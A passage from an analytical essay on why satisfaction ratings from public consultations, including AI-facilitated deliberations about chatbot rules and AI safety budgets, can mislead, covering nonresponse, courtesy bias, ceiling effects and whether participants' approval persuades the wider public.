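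Payment also affects who comes. Kübler and Rochat cite an American experiment in which an offer of $25 made people more willing to attend a discussion. Payment could lower ratings by attracting people with little interest in the subject, or raise them if participants are grateful or hope for another invitation. An organiser could test for these effects by varying the payment at random.

### When people don't reply

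Some people who attend an event never rate it. Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure (2020), in *Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland*, analysed forms from 166,014 patients, who answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. They estimated that about 70% of the most satisfied patients returned the form, compared with about 20% of those whose satisfaction was between 3 and 7. The least satisfied were slightly more likely to reply than those in the middle.

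The researchers had no scores from patients who did not reply, so they inferred the reply rates from a pattern across the surveys, in which higher average satisfaction went with higher response rates (a correlation of 0.61). This assumes that satisfaction affects replies in the same way everywhere, which is doubtful because the pattern did not appear in the five large university hospitals. If the estimates are right, missing replies raised every hospital's average, and raised the lowest averages most. But correcting for this hardly changed the hospitals' ranking (the published and corrected averages had a correlation of 0.98), so comparisons between hospitals were fairly reliable even though every score was too high.

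An invented example shows how much missing answers can matter. Of 1,000 recruits who start an online consultation, 600 complete the final survey, and 87% of those (522 people) are satisfied. The share of all recruits who are satisfied depends on the other 400:

If none of the 400 are satisfied: 522 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 52%

If all of the 400 are satisfied: (522 + 400) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 92%

The survey alone can't narrow this range. But if 30% of dissatisfied recruits and about 71% of satisfied ones replied, a smaller difference than in the Swiss estimates, the 78 dissatisfied replies would represent 260 people and the 522 satisfied replies 740. True satisfaction would then be 74%.

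Asking some of the missing people would be better than guessing. The organiser could choose 50 of the 400 at random and keep contacting them until they all answer. If 30 of the 50 are satisfied, the estimate for all 1,000 recruits is 76%, give or take about five points. Answers from these 50 reluctant people would improve the estimate more than several hundred extra answers from volunteers.

### Politeness, agreement and effort

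Participants may also give high ratings to please the host. In *"Yours is better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people compared two pieces of technology. People were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. Participants in a company's forum, who know the company has paid for their weekend, have a similar reason to rate it highly.

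Health researchers call this courtesy bias, but they don't always find it. For *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025) surveyed women who had recently given birth in Nairobi and Lusaka. Some answered in person at a health facility, and others answered by phone after going home. If the women in the facilities had been holding back complaints, they should have given higher scores. In Nairobi the average score was 70.2 out of 100 in the facilities and 69.3 by phone, and in Lusaka it was 56.8 and 57.5. The study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about four points. A randomised trial, *Does it matter whether the recipient of patient questionnaires in general practice is the general practitioner or an independent researcher*, found no difference in satisfaction between patients whose answers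 went to their GP and those whose answers went to a researcher. The trial team did suspect that patients gave more flattering answers to detailed questions about their own behaviour.

Another comparison had the opposite result. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* reports that emergency patients gave higher ratings in real-time surveys than on the forms that hospitals usually post to them after their visit. But few people return the posted forms, so the two methods may have reached different patients. Courtesy is a plausible explanation for high ratings of AI consultations, but evaluators shouldn't assume it is the right one.

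Jiwani and colleagues' results also show that a general question can get more favorable answers than specific ones. Of the women who answered in Lusaka's facilities, 84% were generally satisfied with their care, but their average score on 30 specific questions about respect, communication and support was 57 out of 100. The women who answered by phone gave nearly the same answers, so fear of offending the staff can't easily explain the difference. The women may have expected little, or forgiven poor treatment because the birth went well. Similarly, a participant might call a forum valuable despite often having no chance to speak.

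The wording of a statement can also raise scores, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys* that many patient surveys in poorer countries use only favourable statements, so agreement may reflect either satisfaction or the wording. In their experiment in Nigeria, patients reported less satisfaction when the statements were negative. Anthis and colleagues used only favourable satisfaction statements in their budget experiment. The tendency to agree can also exaggerate criticism. In Meta's wearables forum, 20% of participants agreed that the software sometimes tried to influence the group, and some of them may have agreed only because of this tendency.

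Finally, people who have worked hard for something may want to believe it was worthwhile, which psychologists call effort justification. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women read embarrassing material aloud before joining a discussion group about sex. These women then rated a deliberately dull recording of the group more highly than did women who had joined more easily.

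The effort of a weekend of briefings and arguments may also raise ratings, but there is little sign that longer consultations score much higher because of it. In Carman and colleagues' healthcare experiment, the 20-hour citizens' panel scored only 0.1 points higher for value than the two-hour meeting. Effort may still have raised both ratings, which were close to the top of the scale.

### Scales with no room at the top

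On each of the five questions in the Swiss hospital surveys, more than half of the patients chose 10, the highest score, including 72% on respectful treatment. If a hospital improves its care, those patients can't give it a higher score, so the average understates the improvement. The same problem can hide differences between consultations. Average satisfaction in Parisi and colleagues' charity discussions was 4.5 out of 5 with or without an AI facilitator. The facilitators may have made no difference, or the scores may have been too close to the maximum to show one.

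The labels on the rating scale also matter. At the end of their experiment, Anthis and colleagues asked people to rate each process from 1 ("Not at all satisfied") to 10 ("Very satisfied"), with "Moderately satisfied" in the middle. Someone with no feelings either way has no obvious number to choose, and an answer in the middle counts as moderate satisfaction.

### Three ways of setting an AI safety budget

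Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago published that experiment in November 2026. It is the most useful comparison so far of ratings for different ways of consulting people about AI. They recruited participants through Prolific, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender, race and politics. Of the 814 people who finished, the researchers excluded 68 who failed an attention check, leaving 746.

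Each person tried three processes in random order, with a different topic each time. They had to divide a budget among four priorities. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos and audio made with AI), the priorities were better detection tools, public education, punishment for people who post them, and a right to have deepfakes removed from websites.

In the first process, direct discussion, the participant joined a text chat with four AI agents that played other people, while another AI system drafted and revised the budget. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf in the same kind of chat. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with AI characters and wrote the budget alone.

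The table shows average satisfaction at the end, then how many standard deviations each of the first two processes scored above the single AI. The last row divides the agent's lead by direct discussion's lead.

| Process | Satisfaction at the end (1 to 10) | Lead at the end | Lead on the satisfaction questionnaire | Lead during the process | Lead on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | 7.6 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
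| Agent as representative | 6.9 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Single AI | 6.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Share of the gap recovered by the agent | | 58% | 68% | 40% | 82% |

Even the least popular process scored above 5.5, the midpoint of the scale. If an organisation had tried only the single AI, it could have truthfully reported that people were more than moderately satisfied, without learning that they would have preferred either of the alternatives.

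People were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves than when an agent represented them, but they did not rate direct discussion as significantly fairer. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in fairness was −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, which makes a large difference unlikely but doesn't prove that people considered the two equally fair. Perceived influence could also have differed even though the combined fairness scores were close.

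Satisfaction with every process tended to be higher among people who used AI more, had more positive attitudes towards it or were more conservative. It was also higher among people who scored higher on social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably. The researchers measured this with statements such as "I am always courteous even to people who are disagreeable." An organiser could therefore raise its average satisfaction rating by recruiting more people with these characteristics.

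These tendencies matter much less when the same people rate several processes. Someone who politely adds a point to every rating raises all three averages but leaves the differences between them unchanged. Politeness towards only one process would still distort the comparison. For example, participants may have guessed that the researchers were most interested in the agents, which could have increased the agents' lead over the single AI but can't explain why people liked direct discussion even more than the agents.

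Anthis and colleagues don't describe any organisation that intended to adopt the budgets, and everyone else in each discussion was an AI character. The experiment therefore can't show how satisfied people would be if they had to share power with other people or live with the result. Participants had not tried a discussion among humans, and when the researchers asked them to compare that with being represented by an agent, opinions were evenly split.

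### How much of the gap did the agents close?

The paper's headline figure of 68% matches the result of the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The other two satisfaction measures in the table are lower.

These measures differ in timing and wording, so none of them is simply the correct one. During each process, people answered the question "Do you like the process so far?" three times. A person watching an agent speak for them might be bored during the process but pleased with the budget later. An advantage of the final ratings is that people had by then tried everything they were comparing. An article that gave only the 68% would be using the most favourable of the three satisfaction results. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses predicted only how the processes would rank, not how much of the gap the agents would close.

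The percentage is also sensitive to small changes in the agent's lead during the process. If the lead had been 0.05 instead of 0.08, the percentage would have been 25%, and with a lead of 0.11 it would have been 55%.

The percentage recovered also depends on how good the baseline is. The rounded averages at the end show the agents recovering 0.8 of 1.5 points, or just over half. If the single AI had averaged only 4.1, the agents would have recovered 2.8 of 3.5 points, or 80%, without being any better. Readers can judge the result more easily from the three averages than from any of these percentages.

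### What comparisons can and can't show

The experiment gives good evidence that people preferred direct discussion to an agent, and an agent to a single AI, but it can't show that any of the three was fair. The researchers gave each participant's agent a random cooperativeness score from 1 to 10, so some participants had a tougher advocate than others by chance. In a separate experiment with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent got a budget closer to its client's wishes when the client told it to be less cooperative.

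The advantage was probably small. In simulations that used only Google's Gemini models, the similarity between the client's preferred budget and the final one differed by about three percentage points between the most and least cooperative agents. But participants saw only their own agents, so their fairness ratings could hardly reflect the inequality, although one participant did complain, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." The organiser of a real consultation would have to examine the agents' instructions to find out whether they gave everyone equally strong representation.

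Comparing the decisions of groups that participants joined with those of groups they did not join can show how much influence they had. In the same simulations, the final budget was on average 75% similar to what each simulated person had wanted, but the budgets of groups they had not joined were 69% similar. Taking part therefore accounted for only about six percentage points. An organiser with many discussion groups could make the same check by comparing each participant's initial preferences with the recommendations of their own group and of the others.

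A comparison group that attends nothing is less useful for interpreting ratings. Meta's 2023 forum had a control group of 1,108 people who only completed two surveys, as Ciesla reports in *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling*. Their answers help show whether the forum changed participants' opinions, but they had no event to rate, so they can't help explain the forum's rating of 8 out of 10. Meta would need a group that attended something else, such as a weekend of good lectures about chatbots. If the lectures also scored 8, the forum's score would be poor evidence that people valued deliberation in particular.

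### A better test

An organiser would have to vary participants' real power to learn whether their ratings reflect it. The 1990 experiment varied when students could speak, but none of them made the decision. The chatbot company could run such a test if it were willing to let the public settle some real questions, such as how the chatbot should word its refusals. It could recruit 630 people, divide them into 63 groups of ten and randomly assign 21 groups to each of three conditions. In the first, each group would choose a rule that the company must keep for six months. In the second, each would make recommendations that the company must answer in writing, and in the third, each would give advice without any promise in return. Everyone would get the same briefing, moderators and payment, and an honest explanation of their group's powers.

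The company should randomly assign people to groups only after they have agreed to take part, because how much power is on offer may affect who comes. Kübler and Rochat cite one experiment in which people were more interested in meetings with binding decisions, and two others in which people preferred purely advisory processes. The company should also follow up with everyone it assigned, including people who leave early, since members of the powerless groups may be more likely to drop out.

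The company would need about 175 people in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of them, if people's answers were independent. People in the same group share an experience, so their answers are not fully independent. Assuming that groups account for about 2% of the variation in ratings, about 210 people per arrangement would be safer. The total for three arrangements would be 630, less than half the size of Meta's 2023 forum.

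Participants would rate the process on the last day and again after the company had acted. If people whose rule the company had adopted rated their influence no higher than people who had only given advice, the question about influence would not be measuring real power. An outside researcher could send the surveys and delay the first one by a week for a random half of the participants, to test whether the good mood of the last day had raised the scores.

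Better questions would help with some of the other problems. *Patient Satisfaction Measurement* cites a review that recommends asking "How fair was the discussion?", with answers such as "slightly fair" and "very fair", instead of asking whether people agree that it was fair. Such questions may take more thought to answer. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions either on a computer or over an intercom with an interviewer. The computer group gave fewer answers meant to make a good impression.

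Changing how people answer may not help if the question is vague. In a health project, researchers let people in Malawi answer privately on a computer, and asked people in Mali and Malawi to express their satisfaction in chickens. *Measuring Quality of Maternal, Neonatal, Child, Reproductive Health and Nutrition Care* reports that neither method seemed to improve the answers to broad questions about satisfaction. Questions about what people had understood were more useful.

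Before the forum, the company should also publish its questions, the score that will count as favourable, the result it will report first and the lowest result it will accept. For example, it could promise to redesign the process unless at least 70% of the people who start it rate its fairness at 7 or higher, with missing answers counted as unfavourable. In the earlier example with 1,000 recruits, counting missing answers this way would have lowered the satisfaction result from 87% to 52%, giving the company a strong reason to find the 400 people who did not reply.

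## Does participants' approval carry over to people who did not take part?

Even if every participant answered the survey, a consultation's ratings would describe a few hundred people, while the rules of a popular chatbot affect millions. Coglianese objects that the survey leaves out everyone who stayed away. People who accept an invitation and stay to the end also differ from those who decline or leave early, even before the event begins. An organiser who uses the ratings as evidence about the public therefore needs some reason to think that other people would agree with the participants. Experiments suggest that people think somewhat better of a decision when ordinary citizens helped to make it, but their opinion depends heavily on the decision itself.

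### People like me

Outsiders might trust participants because participants seem similar to them. They might also approve simply because they know a fair process took place, or because participants explain what they recommended and why.

*Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) describes surveys from British Columbia and Northern Ireland in which people who thought an assembly included "people like me" trusted it more. (A mini-public is a citizens' assembly, jury or similar body of randomly selected people.) These are correlations, and people who already like the idea of an assembly may be more likely to think it includes people like them.

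Organisers usually match participants to the census so that they resemble the public, but people seem to care more about sharing a party or an opinion with them. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, showed 1,151 people in the UK pairs of imaginary assembly members and asked which would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party mattered most. For a climate assembly, sharing the respondent's level of concern about climate change mattered more than sharing their age, sex, region or any other demographic characteristic. When a further 576 people saw both party and climate concern, party mattered most and concern came second.

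Selecting a panel to match the census does little to make its opinions match the population's. Kalayci and colleagues drew 250 simulated panels of 40 from their respondents. With demographic quotas, about 3.8 members of the average panel would have had to change their opinion for the panel to match the whole group's concern about climate change. That was no better than picking people at random, and adding quotas for party reduced the figure only to 3.6. Quotas for climate concern reduced it to 1.4. An AI company that wants sceptics to see people like themselves in its forum should therefore ask people how much they trust AI companies before selecting them. However, the study covers opinions of individual members, so it can't show how much a better-matched panel would raise trust in the whole forum.

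### Judging an assembly from a distance

The most useful test of whether knowing about a process is enough comes from Ireland, where the state has run citizens' assemblies on prominent subjects such as abortion. In *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022), 1,309 Irish adults read about an imaginary decision on a basic income of €200 a week. Respondents first said whether they wanted it, and each was then told that the decision had gone against their preference. In some versions parliament decided, and in others the public decided by referendum. In two-thirds of the versions, a citizens' assembly had first made a recommendation, which the final decision either followed or overruled.

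The table shows how each feature changed respondents' ratings on scales from 0 to 10. Without an assembly or a referendum, the average ratings were about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for willingness to accept the decision.

| Feature of the process | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, recommendation followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly, recommendation overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

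An assembly whose advice the authorities followed raised fairness ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. When they overruled it, fairness ratings rose about half as much, and the gain in acceptance could easily be due to chance. Overruling the assembly did not leave people angrier than having no assembly. But respondents read about a single decision, and Germann and colleagues think repeatedly ignoring assemblies might provoke a backlash. They also describe a Belgian experiment on transport policy, *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, in which rejecting both of an assembly's recommendations reduced the assembly's benefit more than rejecting one.

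The difference between following and overruling an assembly is hard to interpret in the Irish design because every respondent got a decision they opposed. The assembly must therefore have disagreed with the respondent when the authorities followed its advice, and agreed when they overruled it. Respondents may have been more accepting when the authorities followed the assembly because the authorities had listened to citizens, or because the respondents had learned that citizens who studied the question disagreed with them. An experiment that included people who got the decision they wanted could help to separate these explanations.

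The assembly mainly affected the ratings of people with little trust in politicians, while those with more trust gave about the same ratings with or without one. This is encouraging for governments that want to reach disaffected citizens, but people who distrust politicians may like an assembly because it gives some of the politicians' work to others. A forum that a company runs for itself might not have the same appeal for people who distrust that company.

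Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, also found that people considered a participatory process fairer than a decision by representatives. This was true in all twelve experiments, with 5,352 people in total, even among those who disliked the result. In ten of the experiments, people only heard or read about the process. In the other two, school classes actually decided whether to keep a sum of money or give it to charity. Only the three Dutch experiments involved anything like a citizens' assembly. People watched a cartoon about a local decision, such as whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees, which the council made either alone or after a forum of 40 randomly chosen residents had discussed it. According to the paper's appendix, the forum raised fairness ratings by 0.09, 0.24 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the council always did what the forum wanted, so these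 results are weak evidence about a consultation whose sponsor may ignore it.

Selecting participants at random may do little to win approval from people who did not take part, though there are other good reasons to do it. *The right kind of participation?*, by Jacobs and Kaufmann, reports a survey experiment in which people considered a process with a randomly selected mini-public more legitimate than one without any participation, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone who chose to come.

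### Real assemblies and their recommendations

Studies of real bodies are less encouraging than those of imaginary decisions. Nearly all the panelists in Oregon's first two Citizens' Initiative Reviews praised the discussion. *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2023) reports a survey of voters in three US states, in which the average respondent was unsure about such reviews or leaned towards distrust. Telling voters how the reviews worked did not make the reviews seem more legitimate. One result suggested that people trusted a review less when they knew it had heard from advocates on both sides, although participants and theorists usually count this in its favour. The panelists and voters answered different questions, so nobody can calculate the gap between them, but high ratings from panelists did not guarantee the electorate's trust.

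Himmelroos and colleagues told 2,992 people in Finland about a citizens' jury that had advised the environment ministry on climate policy in 2021, and varied the details each person read to test which ones raised trust in the jury. Reading the jury's recommendations and the reasons for them raised overall trust, while information about random selection improved only some aspects of it. Trust did not rise when people learned that members had heard from experts, or that university researchers had organised the jury, although 80% of Finns trust universities.

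These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Irish and Dutch experiments compared a decision that involved citizens with one that did not, while the Finnish experiment compared different descriptions of the same jury. People may give an authority some credit for involving citizens but pay little attention to how it does so. If so, Meta's partnership with Stanford may improve its forums without much changing the opinions of people who read about them. However, the Finnish sponsor was a government ministry, and an independent partner might matter more when people are suspicious of the sponsor.

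The Finnish experiment, in which outsiders read the jury's reasons, is also the best evidence that participants can persuade outsiders by explaining themselves. But none of the Irish, Dutch or Finnish experiments gave people the participants' ratings of the process, so they don't show whether publishing a figure such as 87% would change anyone's mind.

Researchers use the term "spillover effects" for such effects on non-participants and for lasting effects on participants. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) reviewed 60 studies of spillover effects from 1999 to 2018 and concluded that the evidence for most of these effects was tentative or mixed. The newer experiments add to the evidence that non-participants can respond to a consultation, but mostly when a researcher shows them a description of it.

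### The procedure and the result

People who like a decision tend to think well of how the authority made it. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary both the procedure and the outcome. Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, did this in 28 Swedish experiments, nine of which supplied the rest of Werner and Marien's data. In the one with the most representative sample, 1,001 adults said whether they wanted their municipality to ban begging. They then read that either the local council or a referendum had introduced the ban or rejected it. On scales from 0 to 1, the effects were:

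| | Perceived fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of council | +0.123 | +0.024 |
| Getting the preferred result | +0.258 | +0.416 |

The referendum made the decision seem fairer, but its effect on acceptance was too small to distinguish from zero. Each additional point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.467 points more acceptance. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123 points, which should have raised acceptance by about 0.057 points (0.123 × 0.467), but an opposing effect of 0.034 points offset more than half of that. In the other 27 experiments, the procedure had a significant overall effect on acceptance in only seven, while getting the preferred result had one in all 27.

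Suppose 70% of the public want the chatbot to answer medical questions and 30% do not. Choosing the majority's rule instead of the minority's puts another 40% of the public on the winning side. If people reacted as the Swedes did, average acceptance would rise by 0.4 × 0.416 ≈ 0.17, about seven times the gain from holding a referendum.

The average may hide an effect on losers, the people a fair procedure is supposed to reconcile to the outcome. In Werner and Marien's analysis of the begging experiment, the referendum raised fairness ratings by 0.20 among losers and 0.06 among winners. That experiment was the largest of their twelve and the only one with a clear difference between the two groups. In the Irish experiment, where everyone lost, a referendum also raised acceptance. Procedure probably matters to some losers, but less than getting their way would have.

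In other research by Esaiasson and co-authors, politicians gained more by listening and explaining themselves than by following majority opinion, as long as people believed the politicians had paid attention. People who disliked the decision found it hard to believe they had. A participant in the voting experiment by Fulay and colleagues described the same attitude: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

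A consultation can still increase acceptance by helping a company find a rule that more people like. But discussion changes participants' minds, and people who did not take part have not heard the same evidence. The Castelfranco jurors, for example, came to oppose the biomass plant almost unanimously. A company that followed a forum like that would be adopting an informed judgment, which could be a good reason to follow it, but the rule might be unpopular with everyone else.

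### Who hears about it

In all these experiments, people judged the process just after learning about it or going through it. Outside an experiment, most might never hear of it. A little over 60% of the Irish respondents had heard of the country's best-known citizens' assembly, which the state organised and the media covered widely. Even in the experiment, 22% could not correctly say, a few minutes after reading about a decision, whether it had involved an assembly.

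If 5% of a chatbot's users hear that the company held a forum and followed its advice, and they react as the Irish respondents did, the average fairness rating among all users rises by 0.05 × 0.96 ≈ 0.05 points out of 10. If 60% hear about it, the average rises by about 0.6 points. Publicity might therefore do more for the company's standing than improving an already popular event.

Outsiders who hear about the forum have not had the experience that participants are rating. They did not meet the moderators, question the experts or have anyone listen to them. This may be why a referendum, which gives everyone a vote, raised Irish respondents' ratings more than an assembly did.

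### When a company makes the rules

No published experiment appears to have tested how outsiders judge AI rules made with public input, whether sponsored by a company or a government. Fulay and colleagues questioned only participants.

The closest evidence is about content moderation on social media. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to judge imaginary juries that decided whether posts were harmfully misleading. *Essays on Content Moderation Interventions for Addressing Online Misinformation* (2025), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that people considered juries of experts more legitimate than juries of ordinary people or a computer algorithm. They considered juries of ordinary people more legitimate if the juries were larger, discussed the content, knew something about the subject,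 or matched the nation's population or its political balance. A company that consults the public about medical answers might therefore reassure outsiders more by showing that doctors also took part.

*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. Whether a moderation decision matched users' own preference was the most consistent influence on whether they saw it as legitimate.

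People also have opinions about whether companies should make the rules. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People were about three percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put government rather than technology companies in charge, and 12 points more likely if it put safety ahead of innovation. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. None of the proposals mentioned consulting the public, so the study can't show whether a forum would make company rules more acceptable.

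*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that legitimacy depends on whether the people who live under a system recognise its power as rightful. It suggests asking these people whether they know where to find the rules and whom to petition to change them. Most of a chatbot's users could answer those questions even if they had never heard of a forum.

### Asking both groups the same questions

The chatbot company could find out whether approval carries over by asking its four hundred participants and a random sample of people the rules affect the same fairness questions. The sample should include people who don't use the chatbot but whose relatives or patients do. The company would ask both groups which rule they wanted and how fair they thought its way of deciding was, before it published the rules and again afterwards.

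Before the outsiders answered, the company would randomly split them into three equal groups. The first would read a short, accurate description of the forum, including who kept the power to decide. The second would read the same description and the participants' ratings, and the third would read neither. Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of knowing about the forum, and comparing the first and second would show the added effect of seeing the ratings. The company would report results separately for people who got the rule they wanted and people who did not. In Ireland, an assembly raised acceptance among people on the losing side by an average of only 0.14 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the company would need about 800 people in each group.

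The group that read nothing would show how fair the public considers the rules in ordinary conditions. At the end of the second survey, the company should ask people in this group whether they had ever heard of the forum.
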